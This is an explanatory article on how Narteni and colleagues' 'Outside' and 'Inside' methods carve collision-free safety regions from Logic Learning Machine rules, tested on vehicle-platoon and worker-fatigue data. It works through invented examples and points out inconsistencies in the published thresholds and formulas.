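# Reliability from outside and from inside: two ways to certify a rule-based predictor

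## Rule-based predictors and the two meanings of outside and inside

A rule-based predictor is a machine-learning model that decides by if-then rules, which an algorithm has learned from labelled examples. Engineers consider such models for medicine, driving and other work where a wrong answer can injure someone, mainly because people can read the rules. A readable rule can still be wrong, so someone has to show where the model's "safe" verdicts deserve trust. Narteni, Ferretti and colleagues introduced two methods for doing that, "reliability from outside" and "reliability from inside", in *From Explainable to Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). "Outside" and "inside" can also describe an older and broader distinction, between judging a model by what it does and judging it by what its rules contain, which is easy to confuse with the distinction between the two methods.

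### A platoon that brakes

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control, adjusting their speeds based on the wireless messages they exchange. *Identification of Safety Regions in Vehicle Platooning via Machine Learning* (Mongelli and Muselli, 2018) used learned rules to look for collision-free conditions in a platoon, and the 2021 study returned to the problem.

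In the scenario that Narteni and colleagues simulated, all vehicles travel at the same steady speed, with equal gaps, until the leader brakes. Five numbers describe a run:

- the number of vehicles (3 to 8)
- the leader's braking force (1,000 to 8,000 newtons)
- the packet error rate, meaning the share of wireless messages that fail (0.2 to 0.5)
- the initial gap between vehicles (4 to 9 m)
- the initial speed (10 to 90 km/h)

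A run counts as a collision if the distance between two vehicles drops below 2 m, even if they don't touch. The model takes the five numbers and predicts either collision (the unsafe class, y = 1) or no collision (the safe class, y = 0).

### Rules as boxes

A rule joins conditions on some of the features with "and", then names a class. Narteni's doctoral thesis, *Reliability Assessment Methods for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists twelve rules learned from a related set of platoon runs, all with a packet error rate below 0.5. One of these rules predicts a collision if there are more than 8 vehicles and the initial speed is above 42 km/h.

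Geometrically, each feature is an axis and each run is a point in a five-dimensional space. The condition "speed above 42" divides that space with a flat boundary at right angles to the speed axis. Together, a rule's conditions bound a box, which mlrl-boomer's *Rule Learning Algorithms*, the documentation of a rule-learning library, calls an "axis-aligned, hyper-rectangular region". If a rule leaves a feature out, its box runs the whole length of that axis. The rule above has only two thresholds, so it covers every gap, braking force and packet error rate in its data.

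Boxes also fit some boundaries badly. If a higher speed is safe as long as the gap grows with it, the true boundary between safe and unsafe runs diagonally, and a learner can only approximate it with a staircase of boxes.

Both methods learn their rules with the Logic Learning Machine, an algorithm from the company Rulex. It uses the whole training set to form each rule, so the boxes they define can overlap. A single decision tree avoids this overlap because each input follows exactly one path to one leaf.

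### When rules conflict, or none applies

Overlapping rules do no harm when they predict the same outcome, but two of the twelve platoon rules overlap and predict different ones. One predicts a collision for more than 8 vehicles at 36 km/h or less, and the other predicts no collision for up to 9 vehicles at 32 km/h or less. A platoon of nine vehicles at 30 km/h satisfies both.

The model's answer then depends on how it organises its rules. Molnar's textbook chapter *Decision Rules* distinguishes decision lists from decision sets. In a decision list, the rules are ordered and the first one that applies gives the answer, so swapping the two platoon rules would swap the verdict. A decision set is unordered, so it needs either rules that never overlap or a way to settle conflicts, such as a majority vote, possibly weighted.

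The Logic Learning Machine uses a weighted vote. As Narteni describes it, each rule has a relevance score. For each class, the algorithm adds up the relevance of the rules that apply to the case and divides by the total relevance of all the rules for that class. The class with the larger result wins. Of the twelve platoon rules, four predict collision and eight predict no collision. If all twelve had the same relevance, the nine-vehicle platoon would score 1/4 for collision and 1/8 for no collision, and the verdict would be collision, with a probability of two thirds. The totals include rules that don't apply to this platoon. Adding a collision rule for a distant part of the feature space would therefore lower the collision score here, so one cannot work out the verdict from the two conflicting rules alone.

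The opposite problem is a case that no rule covers. For example, none of the twelve rules applies if the nine vehicles travel at 40 km/h with gaps of 5 m and a packet error rate of 0.4. Models commonly handle such cases with a default rule, which has no conditions and applies when no other rule does. The default is often the most frequent class. In the data behind these rules, 1,941 of 9,873 runs ended in a collision, so the default would be "no collision". The model would then classify this platoon as safe only because the learner found no rule that covers it, which is a poor reason to consider it safe.

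In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) measured how common conflicts between rules are. They use an automatic logic solver to check whether any input could satisfy the conditions of two rules and the background facts that every valid input must obey. If so, the rules overlap. They then negate the conditions of every rule to check whether any valid input can reach the default. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, about 50% overlapped in rule sets from the Orange toolkit, and about 99% in rule sets from Boomer, the library whose documentation appears above.

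Boomer deliberately combines many overlapping rules to gain accuracy, so its figure is less of a problem than it looks. These percentages also don't measure how often conflicts arise in use, because a pair counts as overlapping if at least one possible input satisfies both rules, even if that input never occurs. But conflicts are hard to avoid when rules are short, because two rules that restrict entirely different features always overlap unless some background fact excludes the combination.

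### Missed collisions and false alarms

A predictor with two classes can go wrong in two ways. It can declare a run safe that ends in a collision, which is a false negative. Or it can predict a collision that never comes, which is a false alarm. Two rates matter here:

- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly unsafe cases that the model declares safe.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of truly safe cases that the model declares safe.

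A false alarm makes the platoon drive slower or keep a wider gap than it needed, while a missed collision can kill people. Nobody takes precautions against a missed collision, because the predictor has labelled the situation "safe". Ordinary accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so it is a poor way to judge a collision predictor.

On the platoon test runs of Narteni and colleagues, the Logic Learning Machine reached 85.9% accuracy before any safety analysis, but it missed 24.6% of the collisions (its FNR). The published rates imply that collisions made up roughly 8% of the test runs. A model that always predicted "no collision" would therefore have been more accurate, at about 92%, despite missing every collision.

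False alarms still matter, because a model can reach an FNR of zero by never declaring anything safe. Narteni, Orani and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity of Logic Learning Machine for reliability in safety-critical systems*, therefore sought the largest TNR with an FNR of zero. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that one way to avoid collisions is to cut the vehicles' speed drastically.

### Covering and error

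The same kind of counting works for a single rule. For example, another of the twelve platoon rules predicts no collision if there are at most 8 vehicles and the speed is at most 57 km/h. The counts below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| 1,000 runs | Rule applies | Rule does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| No collision (900) | 450 | 450 |
| Collision (100) | 10 | 90 |

A rule's positive class is the class it predicts. Its covering, TP/(TP+FN), is the share of that class that falls inside its box, and its error, FP/(TN+FP), is the share of the other class that does. For this rule, the true positives are the 450 collision-free runs inside its box, so the covering is 450/900 = 0.5. The error is 10/100 = 0.1. For the Logic Learning Machine's vote, Narteni defines a rule's relevance as covering times (1 − error), which gives 0.45.

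For FNR and TNR, the meaning of "positive" switches to the unsafe class. If someone declares this one box safe and everything else unsafe, the rule's covering is the TNR and its error is the FNR. Lowering the speed limit in the rule shrinks the box. With a limit of 40 km/h, it might hold 300 safe runs and 2 collisions, for a TNR of 0.33 and an FNR of 0.02.

An FNR of 0.1 means that one collision in ten is wrongly predicted safe, not that one safe verdict in ten is wrong. The original box holds 460 runs, of which 10 are collisions, so about 2.2% of its safe verdicts are wrong. The FNR instead divides those 10 by all collisions, inside and outside the box. Both rates are zero when the box contains no collisions, but otherwise they can differ greatly, so anyone who states an error rate needs to say which one it is.

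### Safety regions, and what it means to certify one

A safety region is a part of the feature space where a "safe" verdict is claimed to be never wrong, or wrong at most at a stated rate. It can be one box, several boxes joined together, or what remains after the dangerous boxes are removed. The system uses the region as a monitor, accepting the safe verdict while the platoon's five numbers stay inside it. If they leave the region, the system raises an alert or switches to a more cautious option, such as a lower speed or a human driver.

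People use "certify" for claims backed by quite different amounts of evidence. In its weakest sense, it means only that no collision fell inside the region in a particular set of test runs. A stronger statistical claim gives an upper limit on the error rate for future cases, under stated assumptions about where those cases come from. A logical proof can establish without any test runs that no valid input satisfies two conflicting rules, but it doesn't show that any of the rules matches how vehicles brake.

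Certification also has an official sense, in which an authority approves a system for use. An aviation regulator, for example, wants evidence about the data, the training process and the finished system as well as the model's error rate. Narteni places safety regions within one stage of such a process, the verification of what the model has learned. A region with no missed collisions in testing could be useful evidence at that stage, but approval would require much more.

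### Three uses of the same two words

In the 2021 study, "outside" and "inside" refer to the side of the class boundary where the search for a safety region begins. The Outside method starts from the rules for collisions, adjusts their intervals until they cover every collision in the data, and treats the rest of the space as safe. The Inside method starts from the rules for no collision and trims their intervals until they contain no collisions. Both methods need access to the learned rules and rely on labelled data to check the result. The Outside method therefore does not treat the model as a black box, even though many readers will guess from its name that it does.

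More broadly, the two kinds of assessment use different evidence. Behavioural assessment means judging a predictor by its outputs on test cases or in operation. For example, an assessor can run the platoon model on a thousand cases and count the missed collisions without seeing the rules. The same procedure would work on a neural network. Structural assessment means reading the rules, checking them, or proving properties of them, as Siala and colleagues do with their solver.

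Someone reading the platoon's twelve rules can find that they don't cover nine vehicles at 40 km/h, even if no test run came near that case. But the reader would need a simulation or a road test to find out whether that platoon would crash.

Narteni draws the distinction in a third way, calling reliability "external" when standards and legislation ensure it for a whole system, and "internal" when methods applied to the model itself quantify its uncertainty or guarantee its performance.

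| Use | Outside | Inside | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two methods of Narteni and colleagues | Start from the unsafe class's rules and keep what lies beyond them | Start from the safe class's rules and trim them | The class whose rules start the search |
| Behavioural and structural assessment | Judge the predictor by its outputs | Judge the predictor by its rules | The evidence |
| "External" and "internal" reliability in Narteni's thesis | Standards and legislation for the whole system | Error guarantees for the model | The level at which someone secures reliability |

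The distinctions in the rows don't coincide. The Outside method is "internal" in the thesis's sense, because it works on the model. It is also partly structural and partly behavioural, because it builds its region from the learned rules, but the evidence that the region is safe is a count of collisions in data. The same is true of the Inside method. A larger safety region from one method is therefore not evidence about whether testing a model is better than reading its rules.

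## How the Outside and Inside methods build a safety region

The Outside and Inside methods share most of their steps, which Narteni sets out in the thesis as a single algorithm:

1. Train a rule-based classifier on labelled cases.
2. Rank the features by their influence on the rules for one class, and keep the top few.
3. For each of those features, take the interval that most strongly supports the class.
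4. Combine the intervals into a starting region.
5. Shift the thresholds of the intervals, trying every combination on a grid.
6. Keep the combination that gives the best region.

The Outside method does this with the collision rules and the Inside method with the no-collision rules. The user decides how many features to keep. Most of the published regions use two, because each added threshold multiplies the work. With 100 candidate values per threshold, two thresholds give 10,000 combinations and five give ten billion. Narteni acknowledges that the amount of computation could become a problem with more than two or three features.

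### How the Logic Learning Machine makes rules

The Logic Learning Machine converts each case's speeds and distances into a string of zeros and ones before it searches for rules. *Differential diagnosis of pleural mesothelioma using Logic Learning Machine* (Parodi, Filiberti and colleagues, 2015) gives the clearest account of this process. The study used the algorithm to tell a rare cancer from other diseases of the lung's lining.

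The conversion begins with discretization, which cuts each feature into bins. Suppose the algorithm cuts speed into four bins, at 30, 50 and 70 km/h, and platoon size into three (3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 vehicles). It then applies the "inverse only-one code", which writes a 0 for the bin that contains the value and a 1 for every other bin. A speed of 60 km/h becomes 1101, a platoon of five vehicles becomes 101, and the two together become 1101101.

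Shadow clustering then looks for sets of positions, called "implicants", that hold a 1 in many cases of one class and in few cases of the other. Since a 1 means "not in this bin", an implicant excludes the bins at its positions. For example, one that requires a 1 in the last two speed positions and in the last vehicle position excludes speeds above 50 km/h and platoons of more than six vehicles.

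Rule generation then translates the implicant back into ordinary thresholds. In this example, the rule would apply when the speed is at most 50 km/h and there are at most 6 vehicles. The run at 60 km/h doesn't satisfy it because its third speed bit is 0.

Shadow clustering builds the implicants one at a time. The variant that Parodi and colleagues describe tries to keep each implicant simple while covering as many training cases as possible. In their study, as in the platoon study, the user allowed each rule an error of up to 5% on the training data.

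*Logic Learning Machine creates explicit and stable rules stratifying neuroblastoma patients* (Cangelosi, Blengio and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of a small set of these rules. The algorithm used data from 182 patients with a childhood tumour to learn five rules that predict whether a patient will be alive five years after diagnosis. Two of the rules predict death. One covers 50% of the patients who died and the other 90%. Together they cover 96%, so they overlap heavily.

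When Cangelosi and colleagues added a fourth risk factor, the algorithm produced seven rules, some of which were fragile. One covered two patients, 1.5% of the survivors. Another appeared only if one particular patient was in the training set. The search for a safety region starts from the learned rules, so including or leaving out a single patient can change its starting point.

The software also classifies cases that no rule covers. In the version that Parodi and colleagues used, it finds the rule in each class that the case comes closest to satisfying and counts the conditions that the case fails. It then assigns the class with the lowest count, rather than defaulting to the most frequent class, and breaks ties by the relevance of the satisfied conditions. A platoon that lies outside every box could therefore be classified as "no collision" because it fails only one condition of a no-collision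 rule.

### Ranking conditions, intervals and features

A model can contain dozens of rules, and tuning all their thresholds would take far too long. The methods therefore select the few intervals that matter most by measuring how much worse a rule performs when one of its conditions is removed.

Let r be a rule, c one of its conditions, and r′ the same rule without c. The rule r′ is less strict, so it covers everything that r covers and possibly more. Its error E(r′) is therefore at least as large as E(r). With C(r) for the covering of the original rule, the relevance of the condition is

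R(c) = (E(r′) − E(r)) · C(r).

A condition scores highly if it excludes many cases of the wrong class and belongs to a rule that covers many cases of the right class.

The rule with the invented counts above (at most 8 vehicles and at most 57 km/h) has a covering of 0.5 and an error of 0.1. If it would cover 60 of the 100 collisions without the speed condition, that condition has a relevance of (0.6 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.25. If it would cover only 30 collisions without the vehicle condition, that condition has a relevance of (0.3 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.1, so the speed condition is the more relevant of the two.

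The same value can satisfy conditions in several rules. The 2021 paper by Narteni and colleagues combines the relevances of these conditions as 1 − ∏(1 − R(c)), where the product runs over all rules for the class that contain a condition the value satisfies. Suppose a second safe rule has the condition "at most 40 km/h", with a relevance of 0.2. A speed of 30 km/h satisfies both speed conditions, so its combined relevance is 1 − (1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.2) = 0.4. Further conditions can raise the combined relevance, but not above 1.

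Narteni and colleagues interpret this number as the probability that the value predicts the class. It is safer to treat it as a score, because the formula has the form of a probability that at least one of several independent events occurs, and rules learned from the same runs are not independent. Parodi and colleagues print the formula without the inner "1 −", which must be a mistake, because a single condition with zero relevance would then make the result 1.

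Narteni's thesis refines the calculation for intervals. It cuts each feature's axis at every threshold that appears in the rules, then divides a condition's relevance equally among the pieces that the condition spans. If 40 and 57 are the only speed thresholds, the axis has three pieces:

| Speed | From "at most 57" | From "at most 40" | Combined relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 km/h | 0.125 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.3 |
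| 40 to 57 km/h | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Above 57 km/h | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting the pieces by the last column gives the value ranking for the safe class, with "up to 40 km/h" first. The division penalises wide conditions, so the thesis and the 2021 paper can rank the same intervals differently.

The thesis ranks features using the same column. It multiplies the standard deviation of the combined relevances by the number of pieces, which here gives about 0.123 × 3 = 0.37. A feature whose pieces all have the same relevance gets zero, because knowing its value doesn't help separate the classes.

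The value ranking discards a lot of information. The original rule required a small platoon and a moderate speed together, but the ranking keeps "at most 8 vehicles" and "up to 40 km/h" as separate intervals, with no record that a rule paired them. The search has to combine the intervals again, and it combines them differently from the rules.

### What each method optimizes

Let P be the region that the chosen intervals form, V(P) its volume, N₁ the number of unsafe cases inside it, and D₁ the number of unsafe cases in the whole dataset. The two problems are then:

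- Outside: minimize V(P) subject to N₁ = D₁. The safety region is the complement of P.
- Inside: maximize V(P) subject to N₁ = 0. The safety region is P itself.

The constraints keep every unsafe case in the data out of the safety region. An empty region would also satisfy them, so the volume term rewards making the region as large as possible.

N₁ has to count the true collisions in the region for the constraint to ensure an FNR of zero. The papers define N₁ as the number of points "classified as" unsafe and included in the region, which could refer to the model's predictions. But if N₁ counted only predicted collisions, a region could satisfy the constraint and still contain collisions that the model missed.

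The search moves each threshold by a proportion of its own value. If an interval runs from s to t, the Outside method tries intervals from s − δₛ·s to t + δₜ·t, and the Inside method tries intervals from s + δₛ·s to t − δₜ·t. When the thresholds and δ are positive, the Outside method widens the interval and the Inside method narrows it. The search keeps the new thresholds within the range of the training data.

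### A worked example with ten runs

The following invented dataset has two features. Speed ranges from 0 to 100 km/h and braking force from 0 to 10 kN (thousands of newtons). Four of the ten runs end in a collision.

| Speed (km/h) | Braking (kN) | Outcome | In the Outside region | In the Inside region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | Collision | No | No |
| 90 | 7 | Collision | No | No |
| 60 | 8 | Collision | No | No |
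| 40 | 9 | Collision | No | No |
| 20 | 3 | No collision | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 2 | No collision | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 5 | No collision | Yes | No |
| 60 | 6 | No collision | Yes | No |
| 70 | 5 | No collision | Yes | No |
| 20 | 9 | No collision | No | Yes |

The candidate thresholds are 5, 15, 25 km/h and so on for speed, and 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 kN and so on for braking, plus the ends of each range, so that no run falls on a boundary.

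For the Outside method, suppose the value ranking for collisions gives "speed above 85" and "braking above 8.5". A run counts as unsafe if it lies in either interval. The starting region then covers the collisions at 90 and 40 km/h but misses those at 80 and 60, so the search has to adjust the thresholds. Several settings cover all four collisions:

- "Speed above 75 or braking above 7.5" marks 43.75% of the feature space as unsafe.
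- "Speed above 55 or braking above 8.5" marks 53.25%.
- "Braking above 3.5", at any speed, marks 65%.

Of the settings on the grid, thresholds of 75 and 7.5 give the smallest unsafe region. Its complement, the safety region, has speed at most 75 km/h and braking at most 7.5 kN. The safety region covers 56.25% of the space and holds five of the six collision-free runs, for a TNR of 0.83.

For the Inside method, suppose the ranking for the safe class gives "speed at most 45" and "braking at most 4.5", again joined by "or". This starting region contains two collisions, one that meets the speed condition (40 km/h) and one that meets the braking condition (4 kN). Both thresholds must therefore be lowered, and the largest region without a collision is "speed at most 35 or braking at most 3.5". It covers 57.75% of the space but only three of the six collision-free runs, for a TNR of 0.5.

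The Inside region is slightly larger by volume than the Outside region but much less useful. Both methods maximize the volume of the safety region, although the stated aim is the largest TNR. The two goals differ unless the safe cases are spread evenly. In this example, most of the collision-free runs are in the middle of the space, while the Inside region lies along the edges.

### Rectangles that are not rectangles

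The thesis calls the starting region a hyper-rectangle, and its illustration shows one rectangle inside another. But the formulas define the region as a union of intervals on different features, so a case belongs to it if it satisfies at least one condition, whereas a case in a rectangle must satisfy all of them. The 2021 paper calls its two-feature formula for the Inside method a "rectangle", though the formula contains an "or". In the 2022 article, Narteni and colleagues print the same formula and call it a "surface".

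In the ten-run example, the Inside region is L-shaped, with a vertical strip of low speeds and a horizontal strip of light braking. Each strip must be free of collisions whatever the value of the other feature. The Outside region is a rectangle because it is the complement of "speed above 75 or braking above 7.5", which is "speed at most 75 and braking at most 7.5".

The published platoon regions have the same two forms. The Outside region requires both a packet error rate below about 0.415 and a braking force below about 4,370 N. The Inside region includes any platoon with a packet error rate below about 0.21 or a braking force below about 1,100 N. A platoon that brakes below that force therefore counts as safe at any speed, with any gap and with any packet error rate in the simulated range.

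In the example, an engineer who implemented the methods from the pictures would swap their results, because taking the word "rectangle" literally means joining the unsafe intervals by "and" instead of "or". The smallest rectangle that covers all four collisions would then be "speed above 35 and braking above 3.5". Its complement is "speed at most 35 or braking at most 3.5", which is exactly the Inside region. The same reading of the Inside method would give the largest collision-free rectangle, which is exactly the Outside region. The swap is exact when both methods use the same features and the intervals are one-sided, as they are here.

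Two-sided intervals split the Outside region into separate pieces. If the collision interval for a feature lies in the middle of its axis, the remaining values lie below and above it. With two such features, the safety region consists of four separate corners.

Narteni and colleagues also suggest joining the Outside and Inside regions if both methods rank the same features highest. The union of two collision-free regions is also collision-free, so the FNR stays at zero on the same data. In the ten-run example, the joined region holds all six collision-free runs. Narteni and colleagues mean this union when their figure caption says that the "overlap" of the two regions gives a higher TNR. The surrounding text makes this clear, and the overlap can never hold more safe runs than either region does. The union would still be collision-free if the methods ranked different features highest, although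 a shared pair makes the result easy to draw.

### Thresholds near zero

Moving a threshold by a proportion of its value works tolerably for a speed of 50 km/h. It works badly near zero, because a threshold close to zero barely moves even when the proportion is large, and a threshold of exactly zero doesn't move at all.

This happened with the other dataset that Narteni and colleagues used, motion-sensor readings from 15 people doing a simulated industrial task. Here the unsafe class is fatigue. They standardized each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so every feature averages zero, which is where a threshold between two classes may well lie. Three of the four starting thresholds were 0.03. Moving them to their final positions took δ values of −13, 28 and 57, whereas no δ in the two-feature platoon searches exceeded 0.7 in size. In the thesis, the user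 can set a separate grid step for each feature, which helps, but must then know in advance that one feature needs changes of a few per cent and another several thousand per cent.

Negative thresholds cause a different problem, because adding a proportion of a negative number lowers it. One starting interval for the Inside method was "mean chest acceleration above −0.47", and the published δ is 8.78. The formula s + δₛ·s gives a new threshold of about −4.6, which would widen the interval when the method is supposed to narrow it. The published threshold is 3.65, which matches subtracting δₛ·s instead of adding it. The final region is consistent with the method's aim, but a reader who applies the printed formula will get a different one. Shifting each threshold by a fraction of the feature's range would avoid both problems.

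In the fatigue data, the Outside method narrowed one of its two unsafe intervals, although all three publications describe the method as expanding them. The interval for the position of the back went from "above 0.03" to "above 0.42", while the interval for the variation in wrist movement widened from "above 0.03" to "above −0.81". An "or" joins the two intervals, so one can shrink if the other covers the unsafe cases it drops.

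### Volumes without limits

The interval "speed above 75 km/h" has no upper limit, so it and any region that contains it have infinite volume. The optimization can't compare infinite volumes, so it needs a lower and an upper limit for every feature.

The thesis assumes such limits when it defines a rule. But in the published formulas, the Outside region extends to plus and minus infinity, and so do the final fatigue regions. Narteni and colleagues couldn't find standard ranges for the movements involved, so they trimmed the regions afterwards to the smallest and largest values in each of two age groups. For the position of the back, the lower limit became −2.52 for people aged 40 or under and −1.86 for older people.

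The range of the inputs can change which region the method chooses. Suppose the ten-run dataset gains an eleventh run, a collision-free one at 180 km/h with a braking force of 1 kN, which extends the speed range to 180 km/h. The old Outside region, with limits of 75 km/h and 7.5 kN, has an area of 75 × 7.5 = 562.5. The region "braking at most 3.5 kN at any speed" now has an area of 180 × 3.5 = 630, so the method chooses it instead. The new region contains three of the seven collision-free runs, while the old one would have contained five. The new region also classifies light braking as safe at every speed between 90 and 180 km/h, based on one run.

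Changing units does not cause this problem. Measuring speed in metres per second multiplies every area by the same factor, so the largest region remains the largest. Standardizing the features doesn't change how the volumes compare either, although it makes the proportional shifts worse. The remaining method avoids the problem by maximizing the number of safe cases in the region instead of its volume.

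### Rules with zero error

Two intervals can't follow a complicated boundary between safe and unsafe cases. Narteni and colleagues therefore developed another method, "rules with zero error", which uses complete rules. It trains the classifier so that no rule for the safe class covers any unsafe training case. For the Logic Learning Machine, this means lowering the permitted error from 5% to zero, so that shadow clustering never puts cases of both classes in one cluster.

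Such strict rules tend to be numerous and narrow. On the platoon data, the algorithm produced 99 of them for the safe class, compared with 6 on the fatigue data. A region made of 99 boxes would be hard to read, so the method keeps only a few rules with the highest covering and joins them by "or". For the platoon, it kept four:

- at most 5 vehicles and at most 54.5 km/h
- packet error rate at most 0.295, at most 7 vehicles and at most 86.5 km/h
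- at most 28.5 km/h and packet error rate at most 0.445
- at most 28.5 km/h, at most 6 vehicles and an initial gap of at most 7.86 m

The result is a union of true boxes. Unlike the Inside region, it keeps the combinations that the algorithm learned, so a high speed can be acceptable if the platoon is short and the wireless link is good.

The joined rules can still cover unsafe cases in new data. Narteni attributes these errors to the joining, but if none of the four rules covers an unsafe training case, their union doesn't either. Narteni and colleagues checked the joined rules on test runs, found collisions inside the boxes, and tuned the thresholds again to remove them. Because they tuned on the test runs, zero error on those runs is weaker evidence of safety. The tuning maximizes the covering C(r̂(δ)) subject to an error E(r̂(δ)) of zero, where r̂(δ) denotes the joined rules with shifted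 thresholds. Here that means the largest TNR with an FNR of zero, which is the stated aim.

The search can't always reach an FNR of zero, because it adjusts few thresholds. It tunes only the two highest-ranked features, which for the platoon are speed and packet error rate. If a feature appears in several rules, it tunes only the strictest threshold, to keep the region large. In the platoon rules, the speed limit changed from 28.5 to 28.47 km/h and the packet error limit from 0.295 to 0.212. The first rule didn't change, because it has no condition on packet errors and its speed limit of 54.5 km/h isn't the strictest. If a test collision lies inside the region that rule defines, no setting on the grid can remove it. On the platoon data, the search stopped at an FNR of 0.02.

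The method also works with other rule learners. Narteni and colleagues tried Skope-Rules, a Python library that extracts rules from many decision trees, filters them by precision and recall, and removes near-duplicates. Precision is the share of the cases a rule covers that belong to the class it predicts, so requiring a precision of 1 means requiring zero error.

The tuned Skope-Rules region for the platoon can't be right as printed in the thesis. The speed limit in one rule rises from 45.5 to 75 km/h and a packet error limit rises from 0.32 to 0.37, while the FNR falls from 0.04 to 0.02. Raising a limit in a safe rule can only add runs to the region, so the FNR can't fall on the same data. The likely cause is another reversed sign. The published δ for speed is −0.649, and shifting the limit by the same proportion in the other direction gives about 16 km/h, which would shrink the region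 as intended. Anyone using these thresholds in a vehicle should first recompute them from the data.

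## What the experiments found and why Outside gave larger regions

The Outside method produced a larger safety region than the Inside method on both datasets that Narteni and colleagues used. The two methods start from the rules for different classes, but they also differ in how they join their conditions and, on the fatigue data, in which features they use. The experiments therefore don't establish that a search for safety should start from the rules for the unsafe class.

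### The two datasets

The platoon data came from Plexe, a simulator of vehicle platoons. Narteni and colleagues used 4,744 runs and kept 30% of them, about 1,420, for testing. The published rates imply that 8% of the test runs, or about 110, were collisions. Narteni's thesis gives a different total number of runs but the same regions and error rates.

Another research group had collected the fatigue data. Narteni, Orani and colleagues (2022) describe the task in *On the Intersection of Explainable and Reliable AI for Physical Fatigue Prediction*. Fifteen people simulated warehouse work for 180 minutes. They picked up cartons of 10, 18 or 26 kg, loaded them onto a two-wheeled dolly, moved them and stacked them on a pallet. Sensors at the ankle, hip, wrist and chest recorded their movements. Each person rated their exertion every 10 minutes on the Borg scale, which runs from 6 ("none") to 20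 ("very, very hard"). A rating of 13 or more counted as fatigued.

The researchers excluded heart rate and gender, which left 38 features, and kept 33% of the data for testing. On the test set, the Logic Learning Machine had an accuracy of 82%, an FNR of 29% and a TNR of 95%. These rates imply that about 54% of the test cases were fatigued, so the unsafe class was far more common than in the platoon data.

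The publications don't give the number of fatigue readings. Fifteen people giving a rating every 10 minutes for three hours would produce about 270 ratings. If each rating corresponds to one row of data, the test set had about 90 rows, about 48 of them fatigued. That is very little data for a claim about zero errors.

### What each method achieved

| Method | Fatigue FNR | Fatigue TNR | Platoon FNR | Platoon TNR |
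|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Inside, two features | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Outside, two features | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Outside, three features | – | – | 0 | 0.19 |
| Zero-error rules, before tuning | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Zero-error rules, after tuning | 0 or 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Skope-Rules, before tuning | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
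| Skope-Rules, after tuning | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The search rejects any region that contains an unsafe case, so the zeros for Inside and Outside are not really findings. The experiments did measure the TNR, and it is low. Even the best region with an FNR of zero on the platoon data leaves out 66% of the collision-free runs. A monitor based on it would raise an alert in about two thirds of the situations where no collision was going to happen.

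The fatigue regions are even smaller. If there were 270 readings, about 124 were non-fatigued, so the Outside region would hold about 25 readings and the Inside region about 7. Narteni and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to noise. This is plausible, since someone whose rating rises from 12 to 13 changes class even if they move almost exactly as before.

The zero-error rules kept many more safe cases, but on the fatigue data, tuning them reduced the TNR from 0.75 to 0.42. Tuning mainly changed one threshold, the lower limit for mean hip acceleration, which rose from 0.51 to 1.45 standard deviations above the average. The other tuned threshold, for mean wrist jerk (how abruptly the wrist's acceleration changes), fell from 0.55 to 0.53. This change widens the safe region slightly, so it can't have removed any missed cases.

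The published results of this tuning differ. Narteni and colleagues reported an FNR of 0.02 in 2021. The two 2022 articles and the thesis report 0 with the same TNR, and both articles give the same δ values as the 2021 paper. None of them explains the change. With about 48 fatigued test readings, one missed reading would produce an FNR of 0.02, so the difference may come from a single reading. The rules may also have differed, because the fatigue study prints one of them with an extra condition on wrist acceleration.

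On the platoon data, tuning the zero-error rules lowered TNR by only 10 percentage points, but it left about two of the 110 test collisions in the safety region.

For Skope-Rules, the researchers tried several settings and kept the model with the best precision and recall. After tuning, it still missed 7% of the fatigued cases, slightly more than the Logic Learning Machine's rules had missed before tuning. Narteni concludes that the Logic Learning Machine "always outperformed" Skope-Rules. That is inconsistent with the platoon figures, in which both methods stopped at an FNR of 0.02 and Skope-Rules had the higher TNR, although the thresholds printed for Skope-Rules can't be right.

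### Recomputing the thresholds

The published δ values reproduce the final thresholds of the Outside and Inside regions, but the sign convention changes between experiments. On the platoon data, the Outside method multiplied each threshold by 1 + δ. For the packet error rate, δ = −0.034 gives 0.43 × (1 − 0.034) = 0.4154. On the fatigue data, it multiplied each threshold by 1 − δ. For the position of the back, δ = −13 gives 0.03 × (1 + 13) = 0.42.

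| Region | Starting interval | δ | Final threshold | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon, Outside | Packet error rate above 0.43 | −0.034 | 0.4154 | 1 + δ |
| Platoon, Outside | Braking of 7,500 N or more | −0.416 | 4,370 N | 1 + δ |
| Platoon, Inside | Packet error rate at most 0.33 | 0.356 | 0.2125 | 1 − δ |
| Platoon, Inside | Braking below 3,500 N | 0.686 | 1,100 N | 1 − δ |
| Fatigue, Outside | Back position above 0.03 | −13 | 0.42 | 1 − δ |
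| Fatigue, Outside | Variation in wrist jerk above 0.03 | 28 | −0.81 | 1 − δ |
| Fatigue, Inside | Back position at most 0.03 | 57 | −1.68 | 1 − δ |
| Fatigue, Inside | Mean chest acceleration above −0.47 | 8.78 | 3.65 | 1 − δ |

An engineer who applied the printed Outside formula, s − δ·s, to the platoon data would get a packet error limit of about 0.445 instead of 0.415. The safety region would be larger than the published one and would probably contain collisions, because the search was already supposed to have made the published region as large as it could.

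The fatigue study by Narteni and colleagues has a different inconsistency. It reports the same Inside thresholds (−1.68 and 3.65) and the same TNR as the other publications, but with δ values of 79.96 and 5.71. Those δ values would give thresholds of about −2.37 and 2.21, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong.

### "And" regions and "or" regions

The logical form of the regions can explain why the Outside region was larger on the platoon data. The Outside region joins its two limits with "and", while the Inside region joins them with "or". The features don't explain the difference, because both methods used packet error rate and braking force.

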